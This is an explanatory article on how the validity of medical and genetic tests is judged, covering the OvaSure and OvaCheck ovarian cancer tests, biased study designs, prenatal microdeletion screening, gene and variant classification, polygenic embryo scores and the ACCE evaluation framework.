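LabCorp began selling the test as OvaSure on June 23, 2008, for $220 to $240, to women at high risk. A week later the Society of Gynecologic Oncologists said the test needed more research. Jean McKibben, an ovarian cancer survivor, took it on the first day, and her result put her chance of having cancer at 0.00. Scans a week later showed that the disease had returned. LabCorp said it had never marketed the test for detecting recurrence. One case reveals little about a test's sensitivity, but this one shows how quickly patients can start using a new test for purposes nobody has studied.

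The FDA intervened in August, when Gutman, the head of its office for diagnostic tests, wrote to LabCorp (*OvaSure™ Manufacturer Letter*, 2008). He raised a more basic problem than the PPV. LabCorp was advertising the sensitivity and specificity from the Yale study, which had compared two "strongly clinically biased" groups, one healthy and the other already diagnosed with the cancer. He thought the study could not establish how the test would perform in high-risk women who might or might not be ill.

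The FDA's legal ground was different. Its *Warning Letter* (September 2008) stated that Yale had designed, developed and validated OvaSure, so it was not the kind of laboratory-developed test that the agency usually left alone. LabCorp replied, in a letter quoted by DOTmed, that Yale had only licensed intellectual property to it, but agreed to stop offering the test on October 24. If LabCorp's own scientists had invented the test, the FDA could not have used this ground, even if the evidence had been just as weak. Even the Association for Molecular Pathology's *Facts FDA Ignored* (2015), a rebuttal of the FDA's case for regulating laboratory-developed tests, concedes that OvaSure "lacks validity".

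A large federal screening trial had stored blood from women who seemed healthy when they gave it, 118 of whom later developed ovarian or closely related cancers. In *A framework for evaluating biomarkers for early detection*, Bast, Berg and colleagues later tested Mor's panel and four others on these samples and on samples from 951 matched controls, without telling the laboratories which were which. Of the women diagnosed within a year of giving blood, Mor's panel detected 34 percent, according to Nature, and CA-125 alone detected 63 percent. At 34 percent sensitivity, the panel's PPV among postmenopausal women would be about 2.4 percent even if its specificity had held up.

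### How a study can flatter a test

The wrong prevalence explains the PPV of 99.3 percent but not the drop in sensitivity from 95 percent to 34 percent, because sensitivity is calculated without prevalence. The more likely explanation for the drop is the choice of people in the first study.

Newly diagnosed patients often have advanced cancer, which is easier to detect than early cancer. In the data that Leiser presented, 123 of the 160 samples from patients came from the two later stages, and the test classified all of them correctly. It caught 33 of the 37 early cancers, or 89 percent. The overall sensitivity was 97.5 percent because more than three quarters of the samples came from late cancers. Doctors had already found even the early cancers, whereas a screening test has to work months earlier, when there is less of the tumor to detect. *Prospective evaluation of 92 serum protein biomarkers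 for early detection of ovarian cancer*, a 2022 study of blood taken up to 18 months before diagnosis, found that its markers discriminated poorly in samples taken more than nine months before diagnosis.

Unusually healthy controls inflate specificity in the same way. In practice, some women who take a cancer test have cysts, infections or other conditions that might change the proteins it measures. A study that excludes these women will miss any false positives those conditions cause.

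The two groups can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with health. Nicole Urban, a cancer researcher in Seattle, had found that stress strongly affects prolactin, one of the six proteins in OvaSure. A woman who has just learned that she has ovarian cancer is probably more stressed than one at a routine exam. Once Urban took stress into account, prolactin gave no signal of cancer. Even a perfectly accurate measurement of prolactin could therefore partly reflect the stress of a diagnosis instead of the cancer itself.

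Mor and a colleague later repeated the comparison on a much larger set of samples, including many from early cancers, and the test again separated patients from healthy controls well. A larger study reduces chance error, but it will reproduce the same bias if it recruits its groups in the same way.

A worthless test can look accurate by chance. If a researcher measures 10,000 markers in ten patients and ten healthy people, and each marker has a 50 percent chance of being positive in any person, about two markers will classify at least 18 of the 20 people correctly by chance. A researcher who picks the best marker and reports its performance on the same 20 people will report at least 90 percent accuracy. On the next 20 people, the marker will be right about half the time. Statisticians call this overfitting, and the usual remedy is to choose the marker on one set of samples and measure its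 performance on another.

Alvero and colleagues divided their samples into two sets and blinded the second, which they used for testing. They reported test-set results for four models, with sensitivities from 84 to 98 percent at a specificity of 95 percent, but emphasized the figures for one. Martin McIntosh, another critic in Seattle, complained that the paper highlighted only the best-performing analysis. If researchers use the test set to choose among models, it becomes part of the fitting, though the effect is much smaller with four candidates than with 10,000.

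### OvaCheck

An earlier ovarian cancer test, OvaCheck, shows why even a separate set of samples may not be enough. It grew out of a 2002 paper in The Lancet from a joint program of the National Cancer Institute and the FDA. The researchers ran blood serum through a mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by the ratio of their mass to their electric charge and records the signal strength at each value. Software then searched the readings for a combination of values that separated cancer patients from healthy women. The method did not require knowing which proteins produced the pattern. The reported sensitivity and specificity were nearly perfect.

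According to The Scientist's *Rethinking Clinical Proteomics*, the startup Correlogic licensed LabCorp and Quest Diagnostics to market OvaCheck, a test based on this approach, in late 2003. In its *Letter to Laboratory Corporation of America* (2004), FDA told LabCorp that it could not yet tell whether OvaCheck fell under CLIA alone or might also need premarket review.

The program had posted its raw data online, and Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007), in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*, describe what they and another group of outside statisticians found there. In one data set, readings at two values separated every cancer from every control. One value, 2.79, is far too low to come from a protein or even a single amino acid, and the instrument is unstable in that region. A perfect result where no biological signal should exist suggested that someone had handled the two groups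 of samples differently.

Defenders of the data pointed out that 18 values chosen on an earlier data set also separated the cancers perfectly in this one, which the analysts had treated as a blinded test. That would normally be strong evidence, but Baggerly and colleagues showed that 18 values picked at random did almost as well. They also found that 13 of the 18 chosen values had switched direction between the two data sets, which a real sign of cancer should not do. Where the signal had been higher in cancer patients in the first data set, it was higher in healthy women in the second, or the reverse.

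The clearest fault was in a later data set from a more precise instrument. The technicians ran all of the healthy samples before all of the cancer samples, and the machine broke down partway through, which mainly affected the later samples. Any drift in the instrument would therefore look like a difference between healthy women and cancer patients. Randomizing the order would have taken almost no effort, and the breakdown would then have affected both groups about equally. Statistical analysis cannot fully correct the problem afterward, because the data contain no healthy samples from the affected period to compare with the cancer samples.

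The program's scientists replied that they had planned this order deliberately and had never claimed to have randomized that experiment. But for the data set with the suspicious reading at 2.79, they had said that they mixed patients and controls at random, and they later wrote on their website that they had not. OvaCheck's data had an analytical problem as well as a clinical one. Baggerly and colleagues noticed that the posted values were off by 2.5 to 3.9 percent, though the instrument was supposed to be accurate to a few tenths of a percent, and they suspected a mistake in exporting the files.

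Baggerly and colleagues conclude that the data could not show whether a pattern was caused by cancer or by the laboratory. They blame the design of the experiments, not the technology. The blood of ovarian cancer patients may still have a distinctive pattern.

*Lessons from controversy* (Ransohoff, 2005) says that concerns about reliability delayed the planned launch in early 2004, and the Association for Molecular Pathology says that no one ever offered the test in the United States. The association credits open data and outside experts, and argues that FDA review was unnecessary. The reanalysis does deserve much of the credit, but it was possible because skilled statisticians took an interest and the researchers had posted their raw data, which a company selling a laboratory-developed test has no general duty to do. OvaSure was available to patients for four months even though its critics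 had a published paper to work from.

### Prenatal screening for rare microdeletions

Good study design removes these biases but not the effect of prevalence, as prenatal screening shows. A pregnant woman's blood contains DNA fragments from the placenta. Laboratories can analyze them for signs of a microdeletion, a small missing piece of a chromosome. The best-known example, 22q11.2 deletion syndrome (also called DiGeorge syndrome), can cause heart defects, immune problems and learning difficulties. An accurate reading of the DNA can still lead to a wrong prediction about the fetus, because the placenta occasionally has a genetic change that the fetus lacks, or the deletion may be in the mother's own DNA.

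Dar, Jacobsson and colleagues (2022), in *Cell-free DNA screening for prenatal detection of 22q11.2 deletion syndrome*, followed about 18,000 pregnancies and checked both positive and negative screening results against genetic tests of the fetus or newborn. These checks, and the use of ordinary screening patients, avoid the main faults of the ovarian studies. Twelve of the pregnancies were affected. The test flagged 38, including nine of the twelve, for a PPV of 24 percent. An updated version of the analysis flagged 19, including ten of the twelve, for a PPV of 53 percent.

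The updated version had a specificity of 99.95 percent, better than anything reported for OvaSure. A prevalence of about one in 1,500 raised its PPV. At one in 4,000, a common estimate for this syndrome, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 29 percent. For a deletion that affects one pregnancy in 20,000, the PPV would be about 8 percent.

Prenatal screening for microdeletions appears to have performed poorly in commercial use. Kliff and Bhatia (2022), in the New York Times investigation *When They Warn of Rare Disorders, These Prenatal Tests Are Usually Wrong*, estimated that about 85 percent of positive results for five microdeletions were false. In April 2022, the FDA warned the public about false results from genetic prenatal screening tests, none of which it had reviewed. The agency advised patients to confirm a positive result with a diagnostic test such as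 amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from around the fetus, at a small risk of miscarriage. It said it knew of people who had ended pregnancies based on the screening result alone.

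## How a gene or variant is shown to matter for a disease

Doctors know that a missing piece of chromosome 22 causes disease, so the main doubt about a positive prenatal screen is whether the fetus has the deletion. When a patient has a gene sequenced, the main doubt is often whether a reported variant does any harm, even though the laboratory can be almost certain that she carries it. According to *Congenital hearing loss* (2025), an account of a gene panel used in England, each person's genome differs from the standard reference sequence in 3 to 4 million places, and only a minority of these variants cause an inherited disease.

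Even when the laboratory has read the sequence correctly, a variant matters for a disease only if changes in the gene can cause the disease and this particular variant disrupts the gene. The KIF6 test failed on the first condition. The second can fail too, because a patient can have a harmless variant in a gene whose other variants cause disease. *A proposal of a new evaluation framework towards implementation of genetic tests* (Pitini, D'Andrea and colleagues, 2019) divides clinical validity into "scientific validity", which is the evidence for the first condition, and the test's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values.

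Even when both links hold, some carriers stay well. Penetrance is the share of people with a variant who have the disease. It equals the PPV of a test that reads the variant perfectly, so it depends on whom researchers study. For cancer genes, they have mostly studied families who came to a clinic because several members were ill. Briggs and Slade (2019), in *Evaluating the Integration of Genomics into Cancer Screening Programmes*, cite a variant in the RET gene whose penetrance for a thyroid cancer proved far lower in the general population than first estimated. First estimates can also be too low, as they were for PALB2 and breast cancer.

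Population data limit how high a variant's penetrance can be. If *p* is the prevalence of the disease and *f* is the share of people who carry the variant, penetrance is at most *p*/*f*, which it reaches only if every patient carries the variant. For a disease that affects one person in 2,000 and a variant carried by one in 250, the maximum is 12.5 percent. The true figure would be much lower, because one variant rarely accounts for every case.

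### Grading the evidence for a gene

ClinGen, a consortium funded by the US National Institutes of Health, grades the first link, between a gene and a disease. Strande, Riggs and colleagues describe the method in *Evaluating the Clinical Validity of Gene-Disease Associations* (2017). Curators take one gene and one disease, read the published research, and award points for genetic and experimental evidence. Genetic evidence comes from unrelated patients with suspicious variants, families in which the variant and the disease occur together, and comparisons of patients with healthy controls. Experimental evidence comes from work on proteins, cells and animals. Genetic evidence can earn at most 12 of the 18 possible points, according to *Systematic gene-disease relationship (GDR) curation unveils 61 gene-disease associations* (2023). Curators also cap the points for each type of evidence, so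 that many weak findings cannot add up to a high grade.

| Grade | Points | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Definitive | 12–18 | Other researchers have repeated the finding, and it has generally stood for over three years |
| Strong | 12–18 | The finding has not yet stood long enough to be definitive |
| Moderate | 7–11 | |
| Limited | 1–6 | At least one variant has plausible evidence |
| No reported evidence | None | Nobody has convincingly linked a variant in the gene to a human disease |
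| Disputed or refuted | Not set by points | Experts judge that contrary evidence or flaws in the research undermine the claim |

Specialists in the disease then confirm or change the grade. A definitive grade means the gene certainly plays a role in the disease, but it does not measure penetrance.

Family evidence can be very strong. *Clinical Genetic Testing for the Cardiomyopathies and Arrhythmias* (Garcia, Tahiliani and colleagues, 2016) describes a variant in the gene MYH7 that is linked to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. In four families, relatives with the variant had the disease so consistently that the LOD score was 3.4. This score is a base-10 logarithm, so the pattern was about 2,500 times more likely if the variant and the disease were linked than if they were not. A variant shared by just an affected parent and child is much weaker evidence, because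 a child has a 50% chance of inheriting any given variant from a parent.

### Classifying a variant

For the second link, laboratories generally follow guidelines that two American professional societies published in 2015. A laboratory first looks up how common the variant is, since a common variant is very unlikely to cause a rare disease. It then considers what the variant does to the protein. A variant that cuts the protein short is more suspicious than one that swaps a building block for a similar one. The laboratory also looks for other patients with the variant, checks whether affected relatives carry it and healthy ones do not, and reviews any experiments on it. The guidelines assign a strength to each piece of evidence and give rules for combining the evidence to place the variant in one of five classes: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic or pathogenic.

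A variant of uncertain significance, or VUS, is one for which the evidence is too weak or too contradictory to show whether it causes disease. *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026) puts the probability that it does between 10 and 90 percent. About a third of reports from tests of several genes include at least one VUS. Doctors are not supposed to base treatment on a VUS, but some misread it as a diagnosis.

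The two links are hard to establish separately. Garcia and colleagues, who worked at the testing company Invitae, pointed out that a gene causes a disease only if at least one variant in it does. They therefore counted a gene as proven once they could classify one variant seen in patients as pathogenic. This is logically sound, but the reasoning can become circular. A laboratory that assumes the gene matters may treat any variant that breaks it as harmful, then cite that variant as proof that the gene matters. Garcia and colleagues recognized this risk and urged caution with evidence from unproven genes. According to slides by Laner (2026), the next version of the guidelines will include the gene's grade in variant classification. That version is still a draft, and ClinGen's *SVCv4 Pilot Calculator* is marked as unsuitable for clinical use.

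### Heart panels full of unproven genes

Brugada syndrome is a heart rhythm disorder that affects about one person in 2,000 and can kill without warning. A diagnosis may lead doctors to implant a defibrillator and test the patient's relatives. Hosseini, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Reappraisal of Reported Genes for Sudden Arrhythmic Death*, found 30 accredited laboratories selling gene panels for the syndrome, with a median of 11 genes each. The researchers chose 21 genes that appeared on at least three panels and were supported by at least two papers. Three teams graded every gene by ClinGen's method without seeing one another's work, and a panel of nine specialists made the final decision.

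Only one gene, SCN5A, received a definitive grade. All three teams rated the other 20 as limited, and the specialists voted nine to zero to downgrade them to disputed. Researchers had originally chosen 19 of those 20 because their function made a role in the disease plausible, and had then looked for rare variants in patients. Nearly everyone has some rare variants, so such a search is likely to find one. In the gene KCNJ8, the variant they took to be the cause doubled an electrical current in laboratory cells, which seemed to explain the disease. Later databases showed that one person in 250 carries it, which puts a ceiling on its penetrance, as explained above.

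The evidence for SCN5A was much better. In a separate comparison, 20.4 percent of patients had a rare variant in the gene, against 2.4 percent of healthy controls. The same comparison covered 18 of the disputed genes and found no clear excess of rare variants in patients for any of them. But the SCN5A figures also show why the second link needs its own proof. If patients carry harmless rare variants as often as healthy people do, roughly one in eight of the rare SCN5A variants found in patients is harmless. A negative result also does little to rule out the disease, because only about a fifth of patients have a damaging variant in the gene, according to the review *Brugada Syndrome* (2025).

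Perfect sequencing scores from all 30 laboratories would not have shown any of this. A patient with a rare KCNJ8 variant would still have received an accurate report about a gene with no proven connection to her disease.

Adler, Novelli and colleagues (2020), in *An International, Multicentered, Evidence-Based Reappraisal of Genes*, reassessed 17 genes reported to cause long QT syndrome, in which the heart takes too long to reset electrically between beats. Three had definitive evidence for the typical disease, four had strong or definitive evidence for unusual forms that appear in young children, and one had moderate evidence. The evidence for the other nine was limited or disputed. Yet when the researchers checked the panels of 36 laboratories in early 2019, each of those nine genes was on 83 to 100 percent of the panels, while the four genes for the childhood forms were on only 39 to 75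 percent.

A perfect sequencing score would not have revealed either mistake. A laboratory cannot misread a gene that it does not test, so it could score 100 percent and still miss a child with one of the unusual forms. It could also correctly report a variant in KCNE2, a gene that strong evidence links to long QT brought on by drugs or mineral imbalances, but that no evidence links to the inherited disease. A doctor who knew only that KCNE2 was "a long QT gene" might diagnose the patient's healthy relatives with the inherited disease.

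The two reappraisals are not fully independent, because the cardiologist Michael Gollob designed both and several specialists sat on both panels. The close agreement among the blinded teams shows that trained people apply ClinGen's rules consistently, but not that the rules set the right standard. Better research could also restore the case for a gene classified as "disputed". Still, the argument from population frequency is hard to refute for the variants it covers, even if the scoring is flawed.

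Some experts changed their minds, including John Garcia. In 2016, Garcia and colleagues rated the link between the gene CACNB2 and Brugada syndrome "strong", their term for a proven relationship. He later served on the panel that unanimously disputed the link.

### Benign variants reported as harmful to Black patients

A variant can be wrongly linked to a disease even when other variants in the same gene do cause it. In *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities*, Manrai, Funke and colleagues (2016) examined 94 variants that a reference database had linked to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and that also appeared in a sample of 4,300 white and 2,203 Black Americans. Together the variants were far too common for a disease that affects one person in 500. Five of them accounted for about three quarters of the excess, and all five were significantly more common in Black Americans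 than in white Americans. The most common, a variant in the gene TNNT2, was present in 27 percent of the Black participants, so at most 0.7 percent of its carriers could develop the disease.

The researchers then searched the records of a leading laboratory in Boston. Between 2005 and 2007, it had reported two of these variants as pathogenic or presumed pathogenic, in a total of seven patients. Five patients were of African ancestry, and the records did not give the ancestry of the other two. Six more patients received less definite reports about the same variants. The laboratory later reclassified both variants as benign.

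Seven patients at one laboratory are too few to estimate how common such errors were, but one wrong report can affect a whole family. Relatives with the variant may give up sports and have their hearts checked for years. Those without it may stop having checkups even though they may have inherited the true cause of the family's disease, which remains unknown.

The original studies had compared patients with 85 controls for one variant and 100 for the other. By the rule of three, finding no carriers among 85 people is consistent with a carrier rate as high as about 3.5 percent, some 18 times the prevalence of the disease. The ancestry of the controls mattered even more. Manrai and colleagues calculated that a group of 200 controls would have had a 50 percent chance of showing that one of the variants was benign if 20 of them had been Black. With 200 white controls, the same variant frequencies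 give a chance of about 5 percent.

Perfectly accurate sequencing would have confirmed that these patients had the variants, but it would not have shown how many healthy Black Americans also had them. *Geographical and Ethnic Heterogeneity in Genetic Dilated Cardiomyopathies* (2026) says that knowledge of the genetics of a related heart-muscle disease still comes mainly from people of European ancestry.

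### How often classifications change

Laboratories eventually revise many of their uncertain results, but most stay uncertain for years. *Reclassification of variants of uncertain significance by race, ethnicity, and ancestry* (2025) followed 1,034 such variants in patients at risk for breast cancer at two American institutions. By December 2023, laboratories had reclassified 203 of them, or 20 percent. The rate was 19 percent for white patients, 23 percent for Black patients and 27 percent for Asian patients, but these differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

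According to Mighton and colleagues, between 75 and 95 percent of reclassified variants of uncertain significance move toward benign. A change in the classification criteria can instead move most of them toward pathogenic. *Reassessment of FBN1 variants of uncertain significance using updated ClinGen guidance* (2025) applied new criteria to 72 uncertain variants in the gene altered in Marfan syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, and reclassified at least 41 as likely pathogenic or pathogenic.

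Reclassification rates also depend on how often laboratories reassess variants. *Variant classification changes over time in the clinical molecular diagnostic laboratory setting* (Hahn, 2024) reports that laboratories had reassessed 23.7 percent of variants from hereditary cancer clinics in Ontario and reclassified 7.2 percent. If both figures are shares of all the variants, about 30 percent of the reassessments led to a change. Laboratories probably reassess the variants most likely to change, so reassessing the others would change a smaller share, but probably not zero.

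Positive results seem more stable, at least by the laboratories' own account. In *Prevalence of variant reclassification following hereditary cancer genetic testing*, which covers tests from 2006 to 2018, only 61 (0.7 percent) of the 9,112 variants first classified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic moved to a different clinical category. But new data can cast doubt on such classifications. *Integrating enriched case data from national laboratory testing with population-based case-control analyses* (2026) compared how often breast cancer patients and other people carry particular variants in five cancer genes. Of 120 variants that laboratories had listed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, 24 showed a pattern that counted as evidence that they were benign.

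The two figures are not in direct conflict. The 120 variants each swap one building block of a protein for another, which makes them among the hardest to classify, and evidence toward benign does not by itself overturn a classification. At least one of the 24, and perhaps five, does cause cancer but with reduced penetrance. The five classes suit such variants poorly because they record how sure the laboratory is that a variant causes disease, not how often it does. *Partially functional hypomorphic missense variants in BRCA2 are reduced penetrance pathogenic variants* (2026) identified 70 variants that leave the BRCA2 protein partly working. Laboratories had posted 55 of them to ClinVar, a public database of classifications, and consistently called 42 of those uncertain.

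ClinVar also shows disagreements between laboratories. *The Spectrum of Genetic Causes of Familial Hypercholesterolemia Phenotype* (2026) found that 1,236 of 10,810 ClinVar variants (11 percent) in three genes for inherited high cholesterol had conflicting classifications. That percentage understates how often laboratories disagree when more than one has examined a variant, because the total includes variants classified by only one laboratory, which cannot have a conflict. But some conflicts are between "uncertain" and "likely benign", a difference that should rarely change a patient's treatment.

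Much of the disagreement between laboratories disappears when they have the same evidence and clear instructions. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues gave laboratories the same file of evidence on 30 variants and had them apply the draft rules. Each variant received about 26 classifications. For 28 of the 30, more than 90 percent of the classifications agreed on whether the variant was on the pathogenic side, uncertain or on the benign side. The most disagreement was over a deletion, which 16 classifications called likely pathogenic and ten called uncertain.

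This is close to a best case, because in ordinary work laboratories also differ in the evidence they have. People can agree on how a rule applies and still doubt the answer. All 26 classifications of one variant were "likely benign", but 42 percent of the curators disagreed with that result when asked.

### Correction without a regulator

Opponents of more regulation can point out that, as with OvaCheck, scientists found these errors themselves using shared data. Open databases seem to help. The Human Gene Mutation Database, the reference database that Manrai and colleagues used, still listed four of the five common variants as disease-causing in 2016. *The new frontier of newborn screening* (2026) reports that pathogenic and likely pathogenic variants in ClinVar are reclassified six times as often as those in that database. In Australia, laboratories that compared their evidence on a shared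 platform resolved disagreements in an average of 17 days, according to *Rapid Whole-Genome Sequencing in Critically Ill Infants and Children* (2025).

This reply works well for variants that several laboratories have classified. But Mighton and colleagues found that 78 percent of the more than 4 million variants in ClinVar came from a single laboratory, so those variants have no second classification in the database that could expose a mistake. Laboratories also don't routinely review old results. *Genomic testing for RET in the clinic* (2025) describes reinterpretation as typically reactive and suggests that doctors consider asking for it after three to five years. A corrected database entry helps a patient only if someone contacts her, and the Boston records did not show whether anyone had told the affected families.

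Professional review of the heart panels also came only after they were on sale. The three teams needed 318.5 hours to grade all 21 Brugada genes, which is about eight weeks of work for one person, or 11 hours for each laboratory selling a panel. Hosseini and colleagues note that accreditors do not require laboratories to justify the genes they include, and suspect that competition encouraged laboratories to keep adding more.

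A regulator could have assessed the genes more easily than the variants. If it had asked for the family evidence behind each gene on a Brugada panel, it would have found most of that evidence weak. A reviewer of the Boston laboratory's variants in 2005 could have objected to the small control groups, but the large databases that settled the question did not yet exist. To prevent harm from those reports, someone would have had to recheck the classifications as data arrived and tell the patients about any changes, which approval before sale does not ensure on its own.

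### Adding up thousands of small effects

Most common diseases do not come down to one damaged gene. A polygenic score estimates risk by adding up many common variants, often thousands, each with a tiny effect:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ*

Here *x* is the number of copies of a variant a person has (0, 1 or 2), and *w* is its weight, which researchers estimate by comparing large numbers of people with and without the disease. They do not have to show that any of the variants disrupts a gene. Many are only markers that people tend to inherit together with a nearby variant that affects the disease. The evidence has to come from how well the total predicts disease. Briggs and Slade wrote in 2019 that such scores could place a person in a risk tier within the population but not define that person's individual risk.

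Some companies now offer these scores to couples choosing among embryos created by in vitro fertilization. Suppose a disease affects 1 percent of people, and a score accounts for 10 percent of the variation in underlying risk in the population where researchers developed it. A couple with average risk has five embryos and picks the one with the lowest score. The variance in scores among embryos from the same parents is about half the variance among unrelated people, so this choice lowers the child's underlying risk by about 1.16 × √0.05, or 0.26 standard deviations. In the usual statistical model, where people fall ill if their underlying risk passes a threshold, the child's chance of the disease falls from 1 percent to about 0.44 percent.

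A company could truthfully advertise a 56 percent reduction in risk. It could also say that the chance of avoiding the disease rises from 99 to 99.56 percent, or that about 180 couples would have to choose this way to prevent one case.

Suppose a couple from another population uses the same score, and it accounts for only 2 percent of the variation there. The child's risk would fall only to about 0.72 percent, and about 350 couples would have to use the score to prevent one case. Scores often lose accuracy in a new population. A marker may no longer accompany the causal variant, and variants that matter in the new population may have been too rare in the original one for researchers to detect.

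For adults who buy a score, a further problem is that the average score can differ between populations just because the markers are more common in one of them, even if the disease is not. A cutoff for "high risk" that selects the top 5 percent of one population might then select 20 percent of another. Embryo screening avoids this error because parents compare embryos only with each other, but its predictions are much harder to check. If a disease begins at sixty, researchers must wait six decades to see whether the children develop it. In the meantime, they can test the score on adult siblings, provided that they recruit families from the populations in which the companies sell it.

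## The ACCE framework for evaluating genetic tests

The evidence on a genetic test is usually scattered. Laboratories keep records of how accurately they read the gene, researchers publish papers on its link to disease, and often nobody has studied whether the test benefits patients. ACCE is a list of 44 questions for reviewers bringing this evidence together. The letters stand for analytical validity, clinical validity, clinical utility, and ethical, legal and social implications.

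The CDC's *Introduction to ACCE* traces the method to a 1989 paper by Wald and Cuckle on how to report assessments of screening tests. ACCE's terms came from the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetic Testing, which in 2000 was proposing ways to decide how much review each genetic test needed. From 2000 to 2004, the CDC funded the Foundation for Blood Research to turn these terms into a working procedure and try it out. James Haddow led the project, which reviewed five uses of genetic tests, starting with cystic fibrosis screening in pregnancy.

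### Settling the disorder, the test and the setting

Before looking at any evidence, a reviewer has to answer seven questions that establish which disorder the test is for, which DNA test doctors will use, and who will take it and in what circumstances. Until these are settled, the later questions have no single answer, because predictive values depend on who takes the test.

*The Evaluation of Genomic Applications in Practice and Prevention (EGAPP™) initiative* (Teutsch, Bradley and colleagues, 2010) adds that reviewers should define the disorder by its clinical signs, not by the laboratory result. For example, most patients with hemochromatosis, a disorder in which the body stores too much iron, have two altered copies of the gene HFE, but many people with two altered copies never become ill. If a reviewer defined the disease as having those two copies, everyone counted as a patient would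 test positive, and the test would have a clinical sensitivity of 100 percent by definition.

The setting includes any tests done beforehand. Lynch syndrome is an inherited condition that causes colorectal and other cancers. Sequencing several genes in every patient with colorectal cancer may cost too much, so a hospital might first run a cheaper test on the tumor and sequence only the patients whose results suggest Lynch syndrome. The sequencing would then have a higher PPV than if every patient had it, although the laboratory would do the same work.

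### The 44 questions

| Group | Questions | Example | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disorder and setting | 1–7 | "What is the clinical setting in which the test is to be performed?" | A decision by the reviewers |
| Analytical validity | 8–17 | "How often is the test positive when a mutation is present?" | Blind testing of known samples in several laboratories |
| Clinical validity | 18–25 | "How often is the test positive when the disorder is present?" | Studies of people like those who will take the test |
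| Clinical utility | 26–41 | "Is there an effective remedy, acceptable action, or other measurable benefit?" | Trials comparing tested and untested patients, pilot programs, cost studies |
| Ethical, legal and social implications | 42–44 | "What safeguards have been described and are these safeguards in place and effective?" | Laws, contracts, and research on patients and families |

The examples for analytical and clinical validity are almost the same sentence, but the first is about analytical sensitivity because it refers to "a mutation", and the second is about clinical sensitivity because it refers to "the disorder".

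Some of the less obvious questions help reviewers find problems. One is how often the test gives no usable result. If a laboratory runs 1,000 samples, gets a result from 950 and reads all of those correctly, it can publish an accuracy of 100 percent even though 50 patients got no answer. Another is whether researchers have validated the test in every population that may be offered it. They had not done this for the heart-muscle variants that the Boston laboratory misreported to Black patients.

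Clinical utility has 16 questions, more than any other group. They cover the course of the disease without treatment, the effect of a result on care, and practical matters such as costs, staff and educational materials.

The ethical and legal questions can affect the scientific ones. In the ACCE review of BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which mutations greatly raise the risk of breast cancer, Palomaki and colleagues found large gaps in the evidence on analytical and clinical validity. They attributed these gaps mainly to the cost of sequencing and Myriad Genetic Laboratories' patents on the genes.

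That review also showed the benefit of asking the questions together. Published sources said that about one woman in ten develops breast cancer by the age of 70, that between one in 300 and one in 450 carries a BRCA mutation, and that carriers account for 2 to 10 percent of cases. The 10 percent figure cannot be right if the other two are. Among 9,000 women, 900 would develop breast cancer, and 90 of them would have to be carriers, but a group of that size contains at most 30 carriers. The reviewers looked for values that fit together, using the relation

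clinical sensitivity = (share of women who are carriers × penetrance) / share of women who develop the disease

Their best estimates were that one woman in 380 is a carrier, that 55 percent of carriers develop breast cancer by age 70, and that 9.7 percent of all women do. These figures give a clinical sensitivity of 1.5 percent.

### The cystic fibrosis review

The cystic fibrosis review began with the classic form of the disease. The setting was screening couples who were expecting or planning a child, to find those in which both partners carry a faulty copy of the CFTR gene. The test was a panel recommended by the American College of Medical Genetics. Teutsch and colleagues describe the panel as covering the 23 most common of more than 1,000 known mutations.

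The reviewers found unpublished data showing for the first time that laboratories did this work reliably. Analytical sensitivity was about 98 percent and analytical specificity about 99.7 percent.

Clinical validity varied much more. The panel could identify 78 percent of carrier couples among non-Hispanic white Americans and 42 percent among African Americans. The disease is also rarer among African Americans, at about one in 15,100 compared with one in 2,500. Each child of a carrier couple has a one-in-four chance of having it, so carrier couples are about four times as common as affected children. These figures are enough to calculate what a screening program would find.

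| Per 100,000 couples | Non-Hispanic white | African American |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier couples | 160 | 26 |
| Carrier couples the panel could identify | 125 | 11 |
| Carrier couples it would miss | 35 | 15 |
| Couples screened for each one identified | about 800 | about 9,000 |

The panel detects a larger share of individual carriers than of carrier couples, because identifying a couple requires detecting a mutation in both partners. If the partners' results are independent, the detection rate for individuals is the square root of the rate for couples, which is 88 percent for white carriers and 65 percent for African American carriers.

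Mutations that the laboratory misses add little to the shortfall. If the published rates for couples assume perfect laboratory work, an analytical sensitivity of 98 percent for each partner would lower those rates from 78 to 75 percent and from 42 to 40 percent.

Even when a laboratory tests two populations with equal care, its positive reports can be wrong more often in one than in the other. Suppose it tests 10,000 white people, about 400 of whom are carriers. It will correctly report about 346 carriers as positive and wrongly report 29 people who have no mutation, so 8 percent of its positive reports will be wrong. Among 10,000 African Americans, only about 163 are carriers. The laboratory will correctly report about 103 of them and make about 30 false positive reports, so 22 percent of its positive reports will be wrong. ACCE includes a question about how laboratories confirm positive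 results, and the answer matters far more for African Americans.

For some groups, Palomaki and colleagues warned, finding each carrier could take more than 40 times the resources that it takes in others.

The review could not establish whether screening did more good than harm because the data did not exist. Privacy law and the way insurers paid for care made them hard to collect. Yet professional societies had introduced the screening policy in 2001, before the full review. The College did use the review's results to update its laboratory standards in 2004.

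### An assay and a test

The cystic fibrosis panel is one laboratory procedure with very different clinical performance in two groups of people. In 2007, Burke and Zimmern proposed a distinction between assays and tests that fits such cases, in an expanded version of ACCE for the PHG Foundation, a British genetics policy group. *A Systematic Review of the Value Assessment Frameworks* (Hoxhaj, Govaerts and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the distinction. An assay is a method for detecting or measuring a substance in a sample. A test is an assay that doctors use for a particular disease, population and purpose.

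Analytical validity is mainly a property of the assay, while clinical validity and clinical utility are properties of the test, meaning the assay as used for a particular purpose in particular patients. An accurate sequencing machine therefore has no clinical validity of its own. The HLA-B\*57:01 assay, for example, is a very good test when used before prescribing abacavir but a poor one before prescribing flucloxacillin. A company that calls its product "clinically validated" tells doctors very little unless it also states which patients and what purpose the product was validated for.

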